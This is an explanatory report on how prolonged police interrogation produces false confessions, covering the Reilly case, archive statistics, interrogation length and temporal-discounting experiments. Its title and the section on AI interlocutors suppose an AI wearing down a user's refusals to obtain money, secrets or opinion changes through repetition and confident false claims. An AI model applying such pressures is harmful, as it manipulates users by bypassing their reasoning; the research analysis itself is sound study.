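# How prolonged interrogation wears down resistance, and which of its pressures an AI could apply

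## What is a false confession, and why compare interrogators with AI?

A false confession is an admission of guilt by a person who did not commit the crime. Some people make one unprompted, but the cases psychologists have studied most closely came out of police questioning, often after the suspect had denied everything for hours. Those hours test the suspect's *resolve*, which here means continuing to refuse something, or to hold a position, despite requests to give in. Police interrogation is probably the best-documented setting in which talk, with little or no violence, breaks the resolve of people who have strong reasons to keep it. Some AI systems converse with the same person for weeks, which raises the question of how much of that effect depends on the police setting.

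Peter Reilly was eighteen when he came home from a teen center meeting in Canaan, Connecticut, on the evening of September 28, 1973, and found his mother, Barbara Gibbons, dying on her bedroom floor. He telephoned for help. The state police arrived at 10:02 p.m. and kept him in effective custody from then on. Speziale, the judge at his trial, later set out the timetable in *Reilly v. State* (1976). A strip search found no blood on Reilly's body or clothes. A lieutenant questioned him from about six to eight the next morning. Officers then drove him to Hartford for a polygraph (lie detector) test, which Reilly had requested, and the testing and questioning there lasted more than six hours.

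*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), the main scientific review of the subject, describes how Reilly's statements changed over that day. After the police told him that he had failed an infallible test, he said, "This test is giving me doubts right now." Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He was inferring this from what the police had told him and still had no memory of doing it. Later still, he described a vivid but false memory of slashing his mother's throat with a razor.

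A jury convicted Reilly of manslaughter in 1974, after more than fifteen hours of deliberation. Two years later Speziale granted a new trial, partly because of evidence about when Reilly had called for an ambulance. A neighbor had taken the call during a particular scene of a televised film, and a CBS executive testified that the scene could not have aired before 9:50 p.m. Under the prosecution's theory, Reilly had to kill, wash, change and dump his clothes before the police came. The new timetable left him about twelve minutes, and he spent some of them on the telephone. Speziale found no impropriety in how the police had obtained the confession. The state never tried Reilly again, according to the encyclopedia entry *Peter A. Reilly Trial*.

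Accounts of the case disagree about how long the questioning lasted. Time magazine reported 25 nearly sleepless hours of questioning and testing, while Speziale's opinion describes two sessions totaling a little over eight hours. The two accounts probably count different things, since Reilly spent the whole night in custody before the first session began.

### Three types of false confession

In 1985, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into voluntary, compliant and internalized types, and researchers still use this scheme.

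A *voluntary* false confession comes without pressure from the police. Two hundred people volunteered confessions to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son. The most common motive is perhaps to protect the real offender. In one survey that Kassin and colleagues cite, 17% of young detainees reported having falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they did it to protect someone else. This report mostly sets voluntary confessions aside because nobody wore these people down.

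In a *compliant* false confession, suspects who know they are innocent confess to end the questioning or gain some reward. *Compliance* means doing or saying what someone demands without coming to believe it. The reward can be very small, and case reviews have found people who confessed so that they could sleep, make a phone call or go home. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after lengthy interrogations and immediately retracted their confessions. Juries still convicted them, and they were not exonerated until 2002.

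An *internalized* false confession is made by an innocent person who has come to believe, at least for a time, that they may be guilty. Reilly is the standard example. Another is Michael Crowe, a fourteen-year-old whom police confronted with false evidence about the stabbing of his sister. He said, "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it." How long the belief lasts varies widely. It is often brief, so some researchers prefer the term "persuaded" confession. But among six suspects who confessed to two assumed murders in Iceland in the 1970s, five came to distrust their own memories and held their false beliefs for between a month and several years. Two of Nebraska's Beatrice Six still had vivid "memories" of a killing when DNA tests cleared them of it two decades later.

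One rough way to tell compliance from internalization is to see what happens when the pressure ends. Compliant confessors typically recant almost immediately, as Kassin explained in Behavioral Scientist's *Coerced to Confess*, because they never believed what they said. Someone who has internalized the accusation may still believe it at home. The distinction isn't sharp, though. A statement like "It really looks like I did it" falls somewhere between the two, and one person can move from one to the other in an afternoon.

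Richard Leo and Steven Drizin, who assembled 125 proven American cases, found four ways to prove that a confession was false. It may turn out that no crime took place. In Vermont in 1819, Stephen Boorn was awaiting hanging for a murder when the supposed victim turned up alive in another state. Evidence may show that the confessor could not physically have committed the crime. The police may catch the real offender, or a forensic test such as DNA may rule the confessor out. Reilly's case is closest to physical impossibility, though it is less clear-cut than a DNA case. Nobody ever found the killer, as McCutcheon notes in an article for the Davis Vanguard that also quotes Reilly on what he was "tricked into believing."

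A detailed confession is weaker proof of guilt than it looks. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University lists 455 DNA exonerations in the United States. More than 100 of them involved false confessions, and in nearly all of those cases the confession contained details that prosecutors said only the offender could have known.

### Accusatorial and information-gathering questioning

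Most of the American cases come from *accusatorial interrogation*, which presumes guilt and seeks a confession by making denial stressful and confession easy. Its best-known form is the Reid technique, developed in the 1940s by John Reid, a former police officer. Hundreds of thousands of investigators have since trained in it. The investigator first interviews the suspect and judges from their answers and demeanor whether they are lying. Kassin and colleagues report that research does not support this method of judging, a serious defect because everything afterwards depends on the judgment.

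If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, the interrogation begins in a private room. The investigator flatly asserts that the suspect is guilty, rebuffs denials and presents incriminating evidence, which American law generally allows to be false. The investigator may also use *minimization*, offering sympathy, excuses and moral justifications that lead the suspect to expect leniency without explicitly promising it. Eventually the suspect is asked to choose between a shameful version of the crime and a forgivable one, and innocence is not an option. Choosing either version is a first admission, which the investigator then works to expand into a full narrative with a motive and a sequence of events.

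Innocent and guilty suspects both deny the crime, and in this procedure the investigator treats either denial as resistance. A denial therefore provides almost no information, and an innocent suspect has no obvious way to end the session by telling the truth.

An *information-gathering interview* uses open questions, without presuming guilt, to get an accurate account. England and Wales reformed their law in 1984 after wrongful convictions that rested on false confessions, and in the 1990s the United Kingdom introduced PEACE, an interviewing model based on this approach. Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026), in *European exonerations*, describe it as the first systematic use of the approach; Norway and other countries followed. Change has been slower in the United States, though Wicklander-Zulawski, a large training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, citing the risk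 of false confessions. The two styles differ most in what the questioner counts as success, since an information-gathering interviewer has succeeded even if the result is a consistent, checkable denial.

### How often it happens, and how good the evidence is

Most of the figures come from three archives. In the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989–2020)*, 29% of 375 cases involved false confessions. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower share, 13% (482 of 3,797), for the National Registry of Exonerations, which covers American exonerations of every kind since 1989. The European Registry of Exonerations (EUREX), which opened in 2024, has the highest share, at 35% (51 of 144).

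| Archive | Exonerations | With a false confession | Among homicide cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence Project (US, DNA cases only) | 375 | 29% | 61% (murder convictions) |
| National Registry of Exonerations (US) | 3,797 | 12.7% | 23% (slightly earlier count) |
| EUREX (20 European countries) | 144 | 35.4% | up to 52% (earlier count of 136 cases) |

The archives count different things, so the rows can't be compared directly. The Innocence Project includes cases in which only a co-defendant confessed. Its 61% for murder represents 83 of 137 people, but 20 of those 83 never confessed themselves; without them the share is 46%. Schneider and colleagues admit that the founders of EUREX, the European archive, all specialize in false confessions and may have heard of more such cases. In all three archives, confessions are more common in homicide cases than overall.

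These percentages don't measure the chance that an innocent suspect will confess. The archives leave out people cleared before trial, people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and did not pursue the matter, and people still in prison. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent*, a survey study of forensic patients, calls the true rate difficult, if not impossible, to establish. It also notes that some National Registry cases lack any clear external criterion of innocence.

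Archives are also weak evidence about causes. Long interrogations appear often in the files of people who falsely confessed, but De Beuf and Otgaar (2026) point out in *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium* that most factors in exoneration cases are correlates. To call a factor a cause, a researcher needs to show that it occurs at a different rate in comparison cases, such as accurate convictions or "near misses" in which an innocent defendant escaped conviction.

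Recorded interrogations give more direct evidence of how a confession came about. About 30 American states now require recording for at least some crimes. Researchers can use a recording to work out when the suspect's denials weakened and who first mentioned a detail of the crime. The recording alone usually cannot establish whether the suspect was guilty or what they would have said under gentler questioning.

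Surveys reach people who don't appear in any archive. But a detainee who claims to have confessed falsely may be mistaken or lying, and the researcher can rarely check.

Only experiments, which assign treatments by chance, can cleanly isolate a cause, but they are less realistic than actual cases. Toglia and colleagues note that about 80% of National Registry cases had more than one contributing factor, sometimes arising at different stages of the investigation and trial, while a laboratory study varies a few things at once. Experimenters also can't put volunteers at real risk of a murder conviction. Claims about interrogation are therefore much more reliable when both experiments and the case record support them than when only one does.

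### What changes when the questioner is an AI

A *long-horizon AI interlocutor* is an AI system that talks with the same person over many sessions and remembers or tracks the earlier ones. It would rarely ask for a confession, but it might ask for money, a secret or a change of opinion. As with Reilly, the outcome to measure would be whether a person who had refused goes on refusing.

Resolve can also give way for good reasons, as when a student defends a wrong answer for a week and then drops it after seeing a proof. So it matters how the change came about. *Manipulation* influences a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, whereas persuasion uses reasons and evidence. Interrogators use both. Showing a suspect a genuine fingerprint match is persuasion, while inventing one is manipulation, even if the suspect gives the same reply.

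The history of policing gives some reason to compare interrogators with AI. Until the 1930s, American police routinely extracted confessions through the "third degree", which included beatings, threats and the denial of sleep and food. In 1936, in *Brown v. Mississippi*, the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of three Black defendants whose confessions had come from beatings, and police departments moved toward psychological methods. Much of the modern record of interrogation therefore shows the effects of talk.

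The main obstacle to applying this record to AI is that the talk took place in custody. An interrogator decides when the suspect may leave, sleep or speak to anyone else, and is backed by the power of the state. An AI has only conversation and whatever the user has connected it to, such as a calendar or a bank account, and the user can ordinarily close the window. But a police interrogation is usually over within days, while an AI may talk with a user for months.

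Real interrogations nearly always combine talk with custody, so case files alone cannot show which one caused a confession. The police could have told Reilly by text message that he had failed an infallible test, but they could not have kept him up all night that way. If his resolve broke mainly because he was exhausted and could not leave, an AI should find it hard to reproduce the effect. If it broke because a source he trusted kept telling him, with complete confidence, something false about himself, an AI's lack of physical control may matter much less. For each pressure interrogators use, we therefore need to know which effects remain when the questioner controls neither the room nor the person's body.

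## How long does it take before people give in?

The best-known figures come from *False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004), which assembled 125 proven false confessions in the United States. In the 44 cases where Drizin and Leo could establish the length of the interrogation, the median was twelve hours and the mean was 16.3 hours. Those cases make up only about a third of the sample, partly because the police had almost never recorded the questioning.

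| Interrogation lasted more than | People | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 37 | 84% |
| 12 hours | 22 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 5 | 11% |
| 48 hours | 2 | 5% |
| 72 hours (the longest was under 96) | 1 | 2% |

Of the 44 interrogations, 34% lasted six to 12 hours and 39% lasted 12 to 24 hours. Writers often apply these percentages to all 125 cases. The mistake is easy to make because Drizin and Leo write that more than 80% of "the false confessors" were interrogated for more than six hours. Later writers who remember that the figures cover a subsample tend to get its size wrong. Kassin and colleagues give 47 cases, and one critic gives 47 in one publication and 48 in another, but the rows of the original table add up to 44.

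The table shows that at least 37 of the 125 people in the full sample, or 30%, confessed in interrogations of more than six hours. The share could be as high as 94% if all 81 interrogations of unknown length also lasted that long.

A few extreme cases also raise the mean. The five people whose interrogations ran past 24 hours account for between 27% and 44% of all the hours in the table, depending on where their times fall within their ranges. Without them the mean would be about 10 to 13.5 hours, so the median of twelve hours is probably the better number to remember.

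Ordinary interrogations are much shorter. Drizin and Leo cite research in which more than 90% of routine American interrogations lasted less than two hours, and Kassin and colleagues report that the vast majority in the United States and Britain last between about half an hour and two hours. In a survey of 631 North American investigators, the estimates averaged 1.6 hours for a typical interrogation and 4.2 hours for the longest. Suspects in a separate survey reported an average of 1.5 hours. Among false confessions for which the interrogation's length is known, the median interrogation lasted seven or eight times as long as these typical ones.

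Some of that gap probably reflects the crimes involved. In Drizin and Leo's sample, 81% of the people had confessed to murder, and police presumably question murder suspects for longer than shoplifting suspects, whether or not they confess. It would be fairer to compare these cases with other murder interrogations.

### Does length cause false confessions?

Drizin and Leo wrote that false confessions "tend to be correlated with" lengthy interrogations that wear down an innocent suspect's resistance. There are several reasons to be careful about concluding that the length produced the confession, and the first is what was timed.

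The times run from the start of questioning to the end, including any breaks. Drizin and Leo say in a footnote that they could calculate the length of actual questioning from case records for some people, but for others had only newspaper accounts they couldn't verify. They add that lawyers sometimes report time in custody as time under interrogation. For example, Peter Reilly's ordeal lasted either 25 hours or a little over eight, depending on what one counts.

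Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski (2024) press this objection hardest in *False Confessions*, a review that disputes much of the psychological literature. As they read the method, six hours in custody followed by one hour of questioning would count as seven hours of interrogation. They also cite Cleary's 2014 study of videos of juvenile suspects, which includes the breaks between questioning. During those breaks, most of the young people sat, put their heads on the table or slept, though two wept and another sobbed and struck his head against a wall. Welner and colleagues conclude that waiting in custody doesn't reproduce the stress of interrogation, and that the 2004 figures therefore can't show whether duration raises the risk of a false confession.

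The objection has merit, but they overstate it. They write that Drizin and Leo did not acknowledge adding custody time to interrogation time, although Drizin and Leo warn of that danger in the footnote. Nobody knows how many of the 44 times are inflated, or by how much.

Kassin and colleagues, whose review appeared a few months later, accept the start-to-finish count because, in their account, the suspect is still under pressure between sessions, cut off from friends and family and perhaps losing sleep. The breaks should therefore count if confinement wears suspects down, but not if the questioning does. This matters for AI because a person who talks with one for half an hour a day reaches twelve hours of contact in 24 days, but is free during every break.

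A second difficulty is that all 44 people confessed. The table leaves out innocent suspects who kept denying through equally long interrogations. Welner and colleagues point to two studies that include a comparison. Redlich, Kulish and Steadman (2011) asked offenders with mental illness about their true and false confessions, and interrogations of six hours or more were as common among the true ones as among the false. Cleary and Bull (2021) surveyed 249 inmates and found no association between interrogation length and whether the suspect fully confessed.

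These results are weaker than they look. Both studies rely on people's accounts of their own cases, which Welner and colleagues distrust elsewhere in their review. About 26% of Cleary and Bull's inmates had intended to confess before anyone questioned them. Such people presumably confess early, and grouping them with people who held out for hours could hide an effect of length on those who held out. Redlich's finding is what one would expect if long questioning wore down guilty and innocent suspects alike. It is evidence against using length to tell false confessions from true ones, but it doesn't show that long questioning is harmless.

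Reverse causation is also a problem, because suspects who hold out longer have longer interrogations if the police persist. Among people who eventually confess, length is therefore partly a sign of resolve. The median of twelve hours probably reflects how stubbornly these particular suspects denied the crime, and how determined the police were, at least as much as how long it takes to break an average person.

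Finally, the questioning may change as the hours pass. Welner and colleagues say that police became increasingly forceful and unorthodox in long interrogations that ended in false confessions. If so, a threat made in the tenth hour may have caused the confession, and the previous nine hours may have mattered little. This is plausible, but it's a weak defense of long interrogations if "time and frustration" lead officers to abandon good practice. A four-hour limit would prevent some of the threats too.

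Welner and colleagues also argue that the 125 cases include false guilty pleas, partial admissions and cases of people who insist they never confessed. The effect on the times depends on whether such cases are among the 44.

Both sides of this dispute have an interest in its outcome. John E. Reid and Associates, the firm behind the Reid technique, sells interrogation training and would lose business if courts or police departments concluded that the technique produces false confessions. It has posted the review by Welner and colleagues on its website. On the other side, Leo co-wrote both the 2004 study and the 2025 review, and he testifies in court about disputed confessions.

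Even so, the Reid firm accepts that length matters. John E. Reid and Associates' *Fact Sheet* lists interrogating suspects "for an excessively long period of time" among the coercive behaviors that cause false confessions. It also quotes J. Pete Blair's study of the first 110 DNA exonerations, which counted extremely lengthy interrogation as a coercive tactic and found no false confession by a cognitively normal person without such tactics. The firm argues that investigators who do these things are violating their training.

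The firm also complains about a lack of precision. *A General Outline of Richard Leo's Testimony/Followed by Reid Responses* quotes Leo conceding under questioning that he cannot quantify how much going without food raises the likelihood of a false confession, then extends the concession to "any of the other risk factors." Leo's quoted answer was only about food, but the extension seems fair for interrogation length, because none of the evidence above yields an estimate of how much risk each additional hour adds.

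Very long interrogations are common among false confessions for which the interrogation's length is known, and the length is very probably related to the outcome. The evidence doesn't establish how large the effect is, or whether the length itself causes people to confess.

### More requests or weaker resolve?

Longer questioning could lead people to give in for two reasons. It may give a person more occasions to yield, without making them any more likely to yield at the last than at the first. Or it may weaken their resolve, so that a request they easily refused at the start succeeds later.

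Some invented numbers show how these differ. Suppose a questioner repeats the same request to a large group of people and stops asking anyone who yields. In the first version, everyone still refusing has a 5% chance of yielding to each request. The share still refusing after n requests is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% after ten requests. In the second version, the chance of yielding is 1% at the first request and rises by one percentage point each time, so the share still refusing is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 and so on.

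| Requests so far | Yielded, constant 5% chance | Yielded, rising chance | Rising chance at that request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 43% | 10% |
| 15 | 54% | 72% | 15% |
| 20 | 64% | 90% | 20% |

A researcher who stopped at ten requests would see that 40% of the first group and 43% of the second had given in, and could easily miss the difference. Between the eleventh request and the twentieth, 24 of the 60 people still refusing in the first group give in, compared with 46 of the 57 in the second, which makes the difference obvious.

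A patient questioner who never leaves can get people to give in through repetition alone, without wearing them down. In the first group, nobody's resolve ever weakens, yet nearly two thirds of them eventually yield.

The useful measure is the share of people still refusing who give in at the next request. If that share stays constant, repetition alone can explain how many people eventually give in. If it rises, something is making people more likely to give in, though that might be a change in the questioner's tactics rather than fatigue or discouragement.

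Differences between people make the rate at which they give in harder to interpret. Suppose half of a group have a 10% chance of yielding to any request and the other half never yield. At the first request, 5% of the group give in. By the eleventh, about two thirds of the persuadable half have yielded, and only 2.6% of those still refusing give in. The group seems to grow more resistant, although no individual has changed. A falling rate can therefore hide weakening resistance in some people. Separating that weakening from the change in who is still refusing requires a record of every refusal and a suitable comparison group.

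Drizin and Leo's table can't show how long it takes before people give in, because it includes only people who confessed. It leaves out how many innocent people were still denying at each hour and never confessed. Of the 44 interrogations, 7 (16%) ended within six hours, and 15 of the remaining 37 (41%) ended in the next six. This increase doesn't show that resistance wore down, because the rate in such a sample has to reach 100% eventually, whatever the cause. The table also records how long each interrogation lasted, which may be well past the moment when the suspect first gave way.

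A constant hourly risk of false confession could produce a fairly similar pattern. If innocent suspects had a 5% chance of confessing in each hour, and police questioned each of them until they confessed or 24 hours had passed, about 71% would confess. About 63% of those confessions would come after the sixth hour, even though the hourly risk never rose.

### Time limits

Limiting interrogations reduces the share of people who yield whether the chance of yielding to each request stays constant or rises as resolve erodes, though it helps more if the chance rises. In the invented example, stopping at ten requests instead of twenty cuts that share from 64% to 40% if the chance is constant, and from 90% to 43% if it rises.

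Kassin and colleagues propose time limits on interrogation, or at least flexible guidelines, as a starting point for policy discussions, but they don't specify a number of hours. At a minimum, they want police departments to set internal limits that detectives can exceed only with a supervisor's authorization, renewed at regular intervals. The limits would take into account both breaks and time in detention before questioning.

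In a position paper, John E. Reid and Associates advise investigators to reassess the interrogation, and most likely end it, if a suspect still adamantly maintains his innocence after three to four hours and has made no incriminating statements. The *Fact Sheet* recommends only a re-evaluation.

Critics of long interrogations often cite the firm's advice against going past four hours as an admission that they are dangerous. *The Assessment of Disputed Confessions* (Welner, 2025) says the firm's manual gives this advice because longer sessions tie up investigators and are unlikely to produce anything useful. That may well be the manual's reasoning, but the position paper places the advice under an instruction not to conduct "excessively long interrogations," right after telling investigators not to block the suspect's way out of the room. This placement suggests that saving time isn't the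 only concern.

The advice protects people who deny firmly and consistently, but according to Welner and colleagues, the Reid materials allow longer questioning when a suspect has offered different versions of events. A guilty person may change their story, but so may an innocent person who is tired, frightened or confused, and who probably needs the limit most.

A four-hour limit would restrict ordinary police work only mildly, since investigators say their longest interrogations average about four hours. It would have applied in at least 37 of the 44 timed false-confession cases. It might not have prevented all of those confessions, because the police could have resumed the next day or the suspect could already have given in.

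Since 1986, English law has required the police to allow a detained suspect at least eight hours of continuous rest in any 24. This should help a lot if exhaustion is what weakens people. But if each new request simply has its own chance of success, a night's sleep changes little unless it also reduces the number of requests.

American courts set no fixed limit on the length of questioning and judge each confession on all its circumstances. In *Ashcraft v. Tennessee* (1944), the Supreme Court held that 36 hours of questioning by relays of officers, without sleep or rest, was inherently coercive. Most of the false confessions with known interrogation times followed questioning that lasted longer than the Reid firm's four hours but less than 36.

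The Court has also considered questioning with long breaks. In *Leyra v. Denno* (1954), as Welner and colleagues recount, police questioned Camilo Leyra about the killing of his parents for several ten-hour periods, but let him attend their funeral and sleep at a hotel. When he came back complaining of sinus pain, they brought in a "physician" who was really a psychiatrist skilled in hypnosis, and Leyra confessed to him and then to several other people. The Court threw out all these confessions as parts of one continuous process, even though Leyra spent some of that time outside custody.

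## Why would someone accept a lasting cost for immediate relief?

A suspect faces much the same choice at the first request to confess as at the fiftieth. Another denial brings more questioning straight away, while the suspect expects a confession to end the questioning, with punishment coming months later, if it comes at all. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (2025) treats this trade as a core feature of accusatorial interrogation. Suspects can also stay silent or ask for a lawyer, but someone who doesn't think of those options, or doesn't expect the police to respect them, is left to choose between denying and confessing.

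Confessing for immediate relief isn't always a mistake. In the Salem witch trials of 1692, according to Kassin and colleagues, 55 people confessed, and the authorities executed 19 of the 20 who did not. The courts generally spared people who confessed, so a false confession was probably an innocent person's best chance of survival. A modern murder suspect is in nearly the opposite position, because a confession may end one terrible night but lead to decades in prison. To understand why an innocent person would make that trade, we need to explain why the prison term counts for so little at the time.

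### How a distant punishment loses weight

*Temporal discounting* means giving less weight to a consequence the further off it lies. Psychologists often describe it with a hyperbolic formula, which James Mazur fitted to the choices of pigeons in the 1980s:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is how much a delayed consequence matters now, A is how much it would matter if it came at once, and D is the delay in days. The discount rate, k, differs between people and situations. The higher k is, the faster V falls as the delay grows.

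Suppose that ending the questioning is worth 10 to a suspect, and that the punishment would weigh 100 if it came today but lies 365 days away. At k = 0.02 per day the punishment weighs 100 / 8.3, or about 12, and the suspect holds out. At k = 0.03 it weighs 100 / 11.95, or about 8.4, and the suspect confesses. These are invented numbers, but they show how a modest change can tip a close decision. The discount rate isn't the only thing that can do it:

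| Situation | Relief now | Punishment, as it weighs now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.02 | 10 | 12.0 | Holds out |
| k = 0.03 | 10 | 8.4 | Yields |
| k = 0.02, questioning becomes more unpleasant | 13 | 12.0 | Yields |
| k = 0.02, punishment 500 days away | 10 | 9.1 | Yields |
| k = 0.02, only an 80% chance of punishment | 10 | 9.6 | Yields |

The formula also implies that people can be wrong about what they will do. Two weeks before the interrogation, relief is 14 days away and weighs about 7.0 for the suspect with k = 0.03, while the punishment is 379 days away and weighs about 8.1. The punishment weighs more, so the suspect sincerely plans to hold out, but confesses two weeks later. This reversal can't happen if people discount by a fixed percentage per day, because then adding the same delay to both outcomes shrinks their weights by the same proportion. The reversal may be one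 reason people find it so hard to imagine confessing falsely, since they imagine it when both relief and punishment are far away.

The interrogation experiments below tested only the claim that people give extra weight to near consequences. None of them measured k or showed that a hyperbolic curve fits suspects' decisions better than some other curve.

### Tedious questions now or a police officer later

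Madon, Guyll and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal discounting*, asked students whether they had done criminal and unethical things. In the first experiment, with 81 students, one answer led immediately to a long set of repetitive questions and the other raised the chance of meeting a police officer several weeks later. Denial triggered the questions for some students and admission did for others. Students shifted their answers to avoid the questions, even though this made the police meeting more likely.

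The pressure in these experiments is mild. *Midnight Confessions* (Scherr, Miller and Kassin, 2014) used a later version that asked students about 20 acts, including shoplifting, cutting in line and carrying fireworks across state lines. After each denial, a computer asked 32 questions about how a typical American, or a typical resident of some state, would feel while doing it. Each set took about seven minutes, so denying everything would have meant about 140 minutes of questions. Students who admitted a lot expected an appointment of about an hour with an "Officer Schiller," whom the researchers had made up.

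On those figures, admitting things could be sensible, since an hour with a police officer is shorter than 140 minutes of tedious questions. The second 2012 experiment, with 143 students, addresses much of this problem by swapping the timing, so that students would meet the officer right after the interview and face the repetitive questions weeks later. *Iowa State study examines why innocent suspects may confess to a crime* (2011) explains that students now answered in ways that avoided the officer. If they had simply disliked the questions more than the meeting, they should have kept avoiding the questions, so the timing itself mattered. That doesn't make the students irrational, because a consequence several weeks away may never arrive.

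The experiments can't show how many of the admissions were false. The experimenters randomly assigned the consequences each student faced, so the groups had presumably misbehaved about equally often. If one group admitted to more misbehavior than another, some students in at least one of those groups were answering untruthfully. But they could have been hiding misbehavior when admitting it had unpleasant consequences, rather than inventing it when denying it did. Scherr and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell true admissions from false ones.

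### Does the pull of relief grow?

A longer interview can produce more admissions just because it includes more questions. Resolve weakens only if the preference for immediate relief grows. Madon and colleagues reported in 2013 that this preference did grow. Normile and Scherr (2026), in *Just as I Expected*, summarize the result as showing that the longer the interview lasted, the more readily students gave less weight to the police meeting to avoid the questions in front of them.

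Scherr and colleagues found a similar rise among their 60 students, who admitted to an average of 4.77 of the first ten items and 5.40 of the last ten. They attribute the rise to fatigue, but every student got the items in the same order, so it could also reflect which items came last. The researchers checked that the two halves were about equally serious, but the behaviors in the second half may have been more common among students. They included underage drinking, cheating on schoolwork and not wearing a seat belt.

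A 2019 experiment by Yang and colleagues is better evidence. They told some of their 164 students that the immediate punishment was certain and left others thinking it was uncertain. Certainty made students more short-sighted, and this effect tended to grow as the interview went on. Both groups answered the same items, so the items alone can't easily explain why the gap between the groups widened.

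Scherr and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to study time of day. They recruited "larks," who are most alert early, and "owls," who are most alert late, and randomly assigned them to sessions at 7:30 in the morning or evening. Owls admitted to an average of 13.7 of the 20 items in the morning and 9.4 in the evening. Larks admitted to more in the evening (10.4) than in the morning (8.3), but that difference was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the idea that tired people seek relief, but the reported averages imply that only about ten owls came in the morning, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

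People also respond to questioning they expect but haven't yet faced. In a follow-up that Normile and Scherr describe, students who only expected a long interview made the same kind of short-sighted decisions as students who went through one. The relief a confession offers depends on how much questioning the suspect thinks is left, and interrogators commonly encourage suspects to think it will go on indefinitely. A suspect can therefore give in after an hour because they expect many more, in which case the recorded length of the interrogation understates the pressure they were under.

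Outsiders seem to miss that a suspect may confess just to end the questioning. Normile and Scherr had 253 mock jurors read about a murder suspect who confessed. In one version the police questioned him for six hours, and in the other they questioned him for an hour and a half and he believed he could not leave without confessing. The jurors thought he was more likely to be guilty in the second version.

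### Distance, doubt and the decision model

People may give a punishment little weight because it is far off or because it may never happen. The two reasons are easy to confuse, since distant events are often uncertain too. Yang (2012), in the thesis *How uncertain future consequences exacerbate a propensity...*, examined both with 209 students and the same kind of interview. The police meeting influenced students' answers less when it seemed further off or less likely. Clatch, in *Bargaining for Freedom*, found that the delay until trial and the probability of conviction also influence plea decisions, in which defendants weigh a certain, fairly immediate offer against a later, uncertain trial.

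In 2017 Yueran Yang, Max Guyll and Stephanie Madon combined these pieces in the interrogation decision-making model, which Palo Alto University's *To Deny or Confess Guilt?* summarizes. In this model, a suspect considers the possible outcomes of denying and of confessing. Each outcome has a utility (how good or bad it would be) and a probability, and the suspect discounts distant outcomes. In simplified form, the value of an answer is the sum of utility × probability × discount over all its outcomes, and the suspect gives the answer with the higher value. All these quantities are the suspect's own beliefs, which may be badly wrong. After each answer the situation changes, and the suspect learns from what happened and recalculates.

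Evidence matters so much in this model because only the punishment that confessing *adds* should deter a suspect from confessing. If a suspect expects a 90% chance of conviction after confessing and a 10% chance after denying, confessing adds 80 percentage points. If the police seem to have overwhelming evidence, the chance after denying may rise to 85%, and confessing adds only five points. In the invented example with k = 0.02, the extra punishment then weighs about 0.6, against 10 for relief. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports a consistent pattern in a field study of police interrogations, where suspects who thought the police had strong evidence were more likely to confess than to deny.

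A model with this many adjustable parts can fit almost any result after the fact, so it needs tests that it could fail. *To deny or to confess* (Yang, 2016) reports two, and the model failed one of them. Changing how desirable the distant outcome was affected the answers of 158 students, but changing how desirable the immediate outcome was had no significant effect among 205 students. The second result is a problem for the theory that people confess to escape questioning, which implies that they should confess more readily as the questioning gets worse. The manipulation may have been too weak, since it's hard to make a laboratory interview much more unpleasant without breaking ethical rules. Still, there is stronger evidence that the timing of consequences matters than that making the present more unpleasant produces more admissions.

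### Resistance may rise before it falls

The discounting account might imply that a harsh accusation works immediately, because it makes the present worse and relief more attractive. A related prediction, called "interrogation myopia" in a research proposal listed on Grantome, is that stress narrows suspects' attention to the immediate situation and they lose sight of their long-term interests.

Madon and colleagues proposed a different sequence in 2017. In their two-phase account, an accusation first mobilizes people to resist, somewhat like a fight-or-flight response. Resisting takes effort, and if the demands continue long enough, people run short of self-control and become more likely to choose relief. If that's right, then among people who are still refusing, the share who give in at the next request should start low and rise later.

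Guyll, Madon and their colleagues tested the first phase in 2019. They led some of 296 students to commit misconduct, then accused every student, some in a threatening way and others in a non-threatening way. The threatened students had stronger cardiovascular reactions, paid more attention to information about the accusation and remembered it better. They also resisted self-incrimination more. The effect on resistance doesn't look large, however. The experimenter prompted each student to confess up to three times, and in a supplementary analysis of how many prompts students resisted, the effect of threat narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063).

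An experiment with three prompts can't show how hours of interrogation affect someone. For the second phase, *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* cites preliminary support from the 2017 work, in which students became more susceptible to suggestive questions after repeatedly choosing between short-term relief and long-term goals. The article also reports 2025 experiments, covered in the next section, on whether making such choices uses up self-control.

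Early resistance could also help bring about the long interrogation that wears it down. Suspects tend to become less cooperative when interrogators confront them, and an interrogator who takes this as a sign of guilt may press harder and continue for longer. The account also implies that a questioner who never seems threatening might provoke much less resistance at first, though the 2019 experiment was too short to show whether gentle questioning eventually works better.

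### Why believing in one's innocence can be dangerous

Innocent people often assume that the truth will protect them. Before questioning a suspect in custody, American police must give the Miranda warnings, which explain the rights to silence and a lawyer. The suspect can then waive those rights. In a 2004 experiment by Kassin and Norwick, a "detective" asked 72 people, some of whom had committed a staged theft, to sign a waiver. Of the innocent, 81% signed, compared with 36% of the guilty. Most innocent participants signed even when the detective was hostile. Signing makes sense to someone with nothing to hide, but the signer gives up the easiest ways of stopping the questions.

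The same belief could make the consequences of a false confession seem small. Suppose a guilty suspect is 90% sure that a confession would lead to punishment, while an innocent one puts the chance at 25% because he expects the investigation to show that the confession was false. With k = 0.02, the punishment weighs 10.8 for the guilty suspect and 3.0 for the innocent one. If relief is worth 10 to both, only the innocent suspect confesses. Madon and her co-authors suggested this explanation in 2011, and Yang made a similar argument in the 2012 thesis, but their experiments couldn't test it directly because nobody knew what each student was innocent of.

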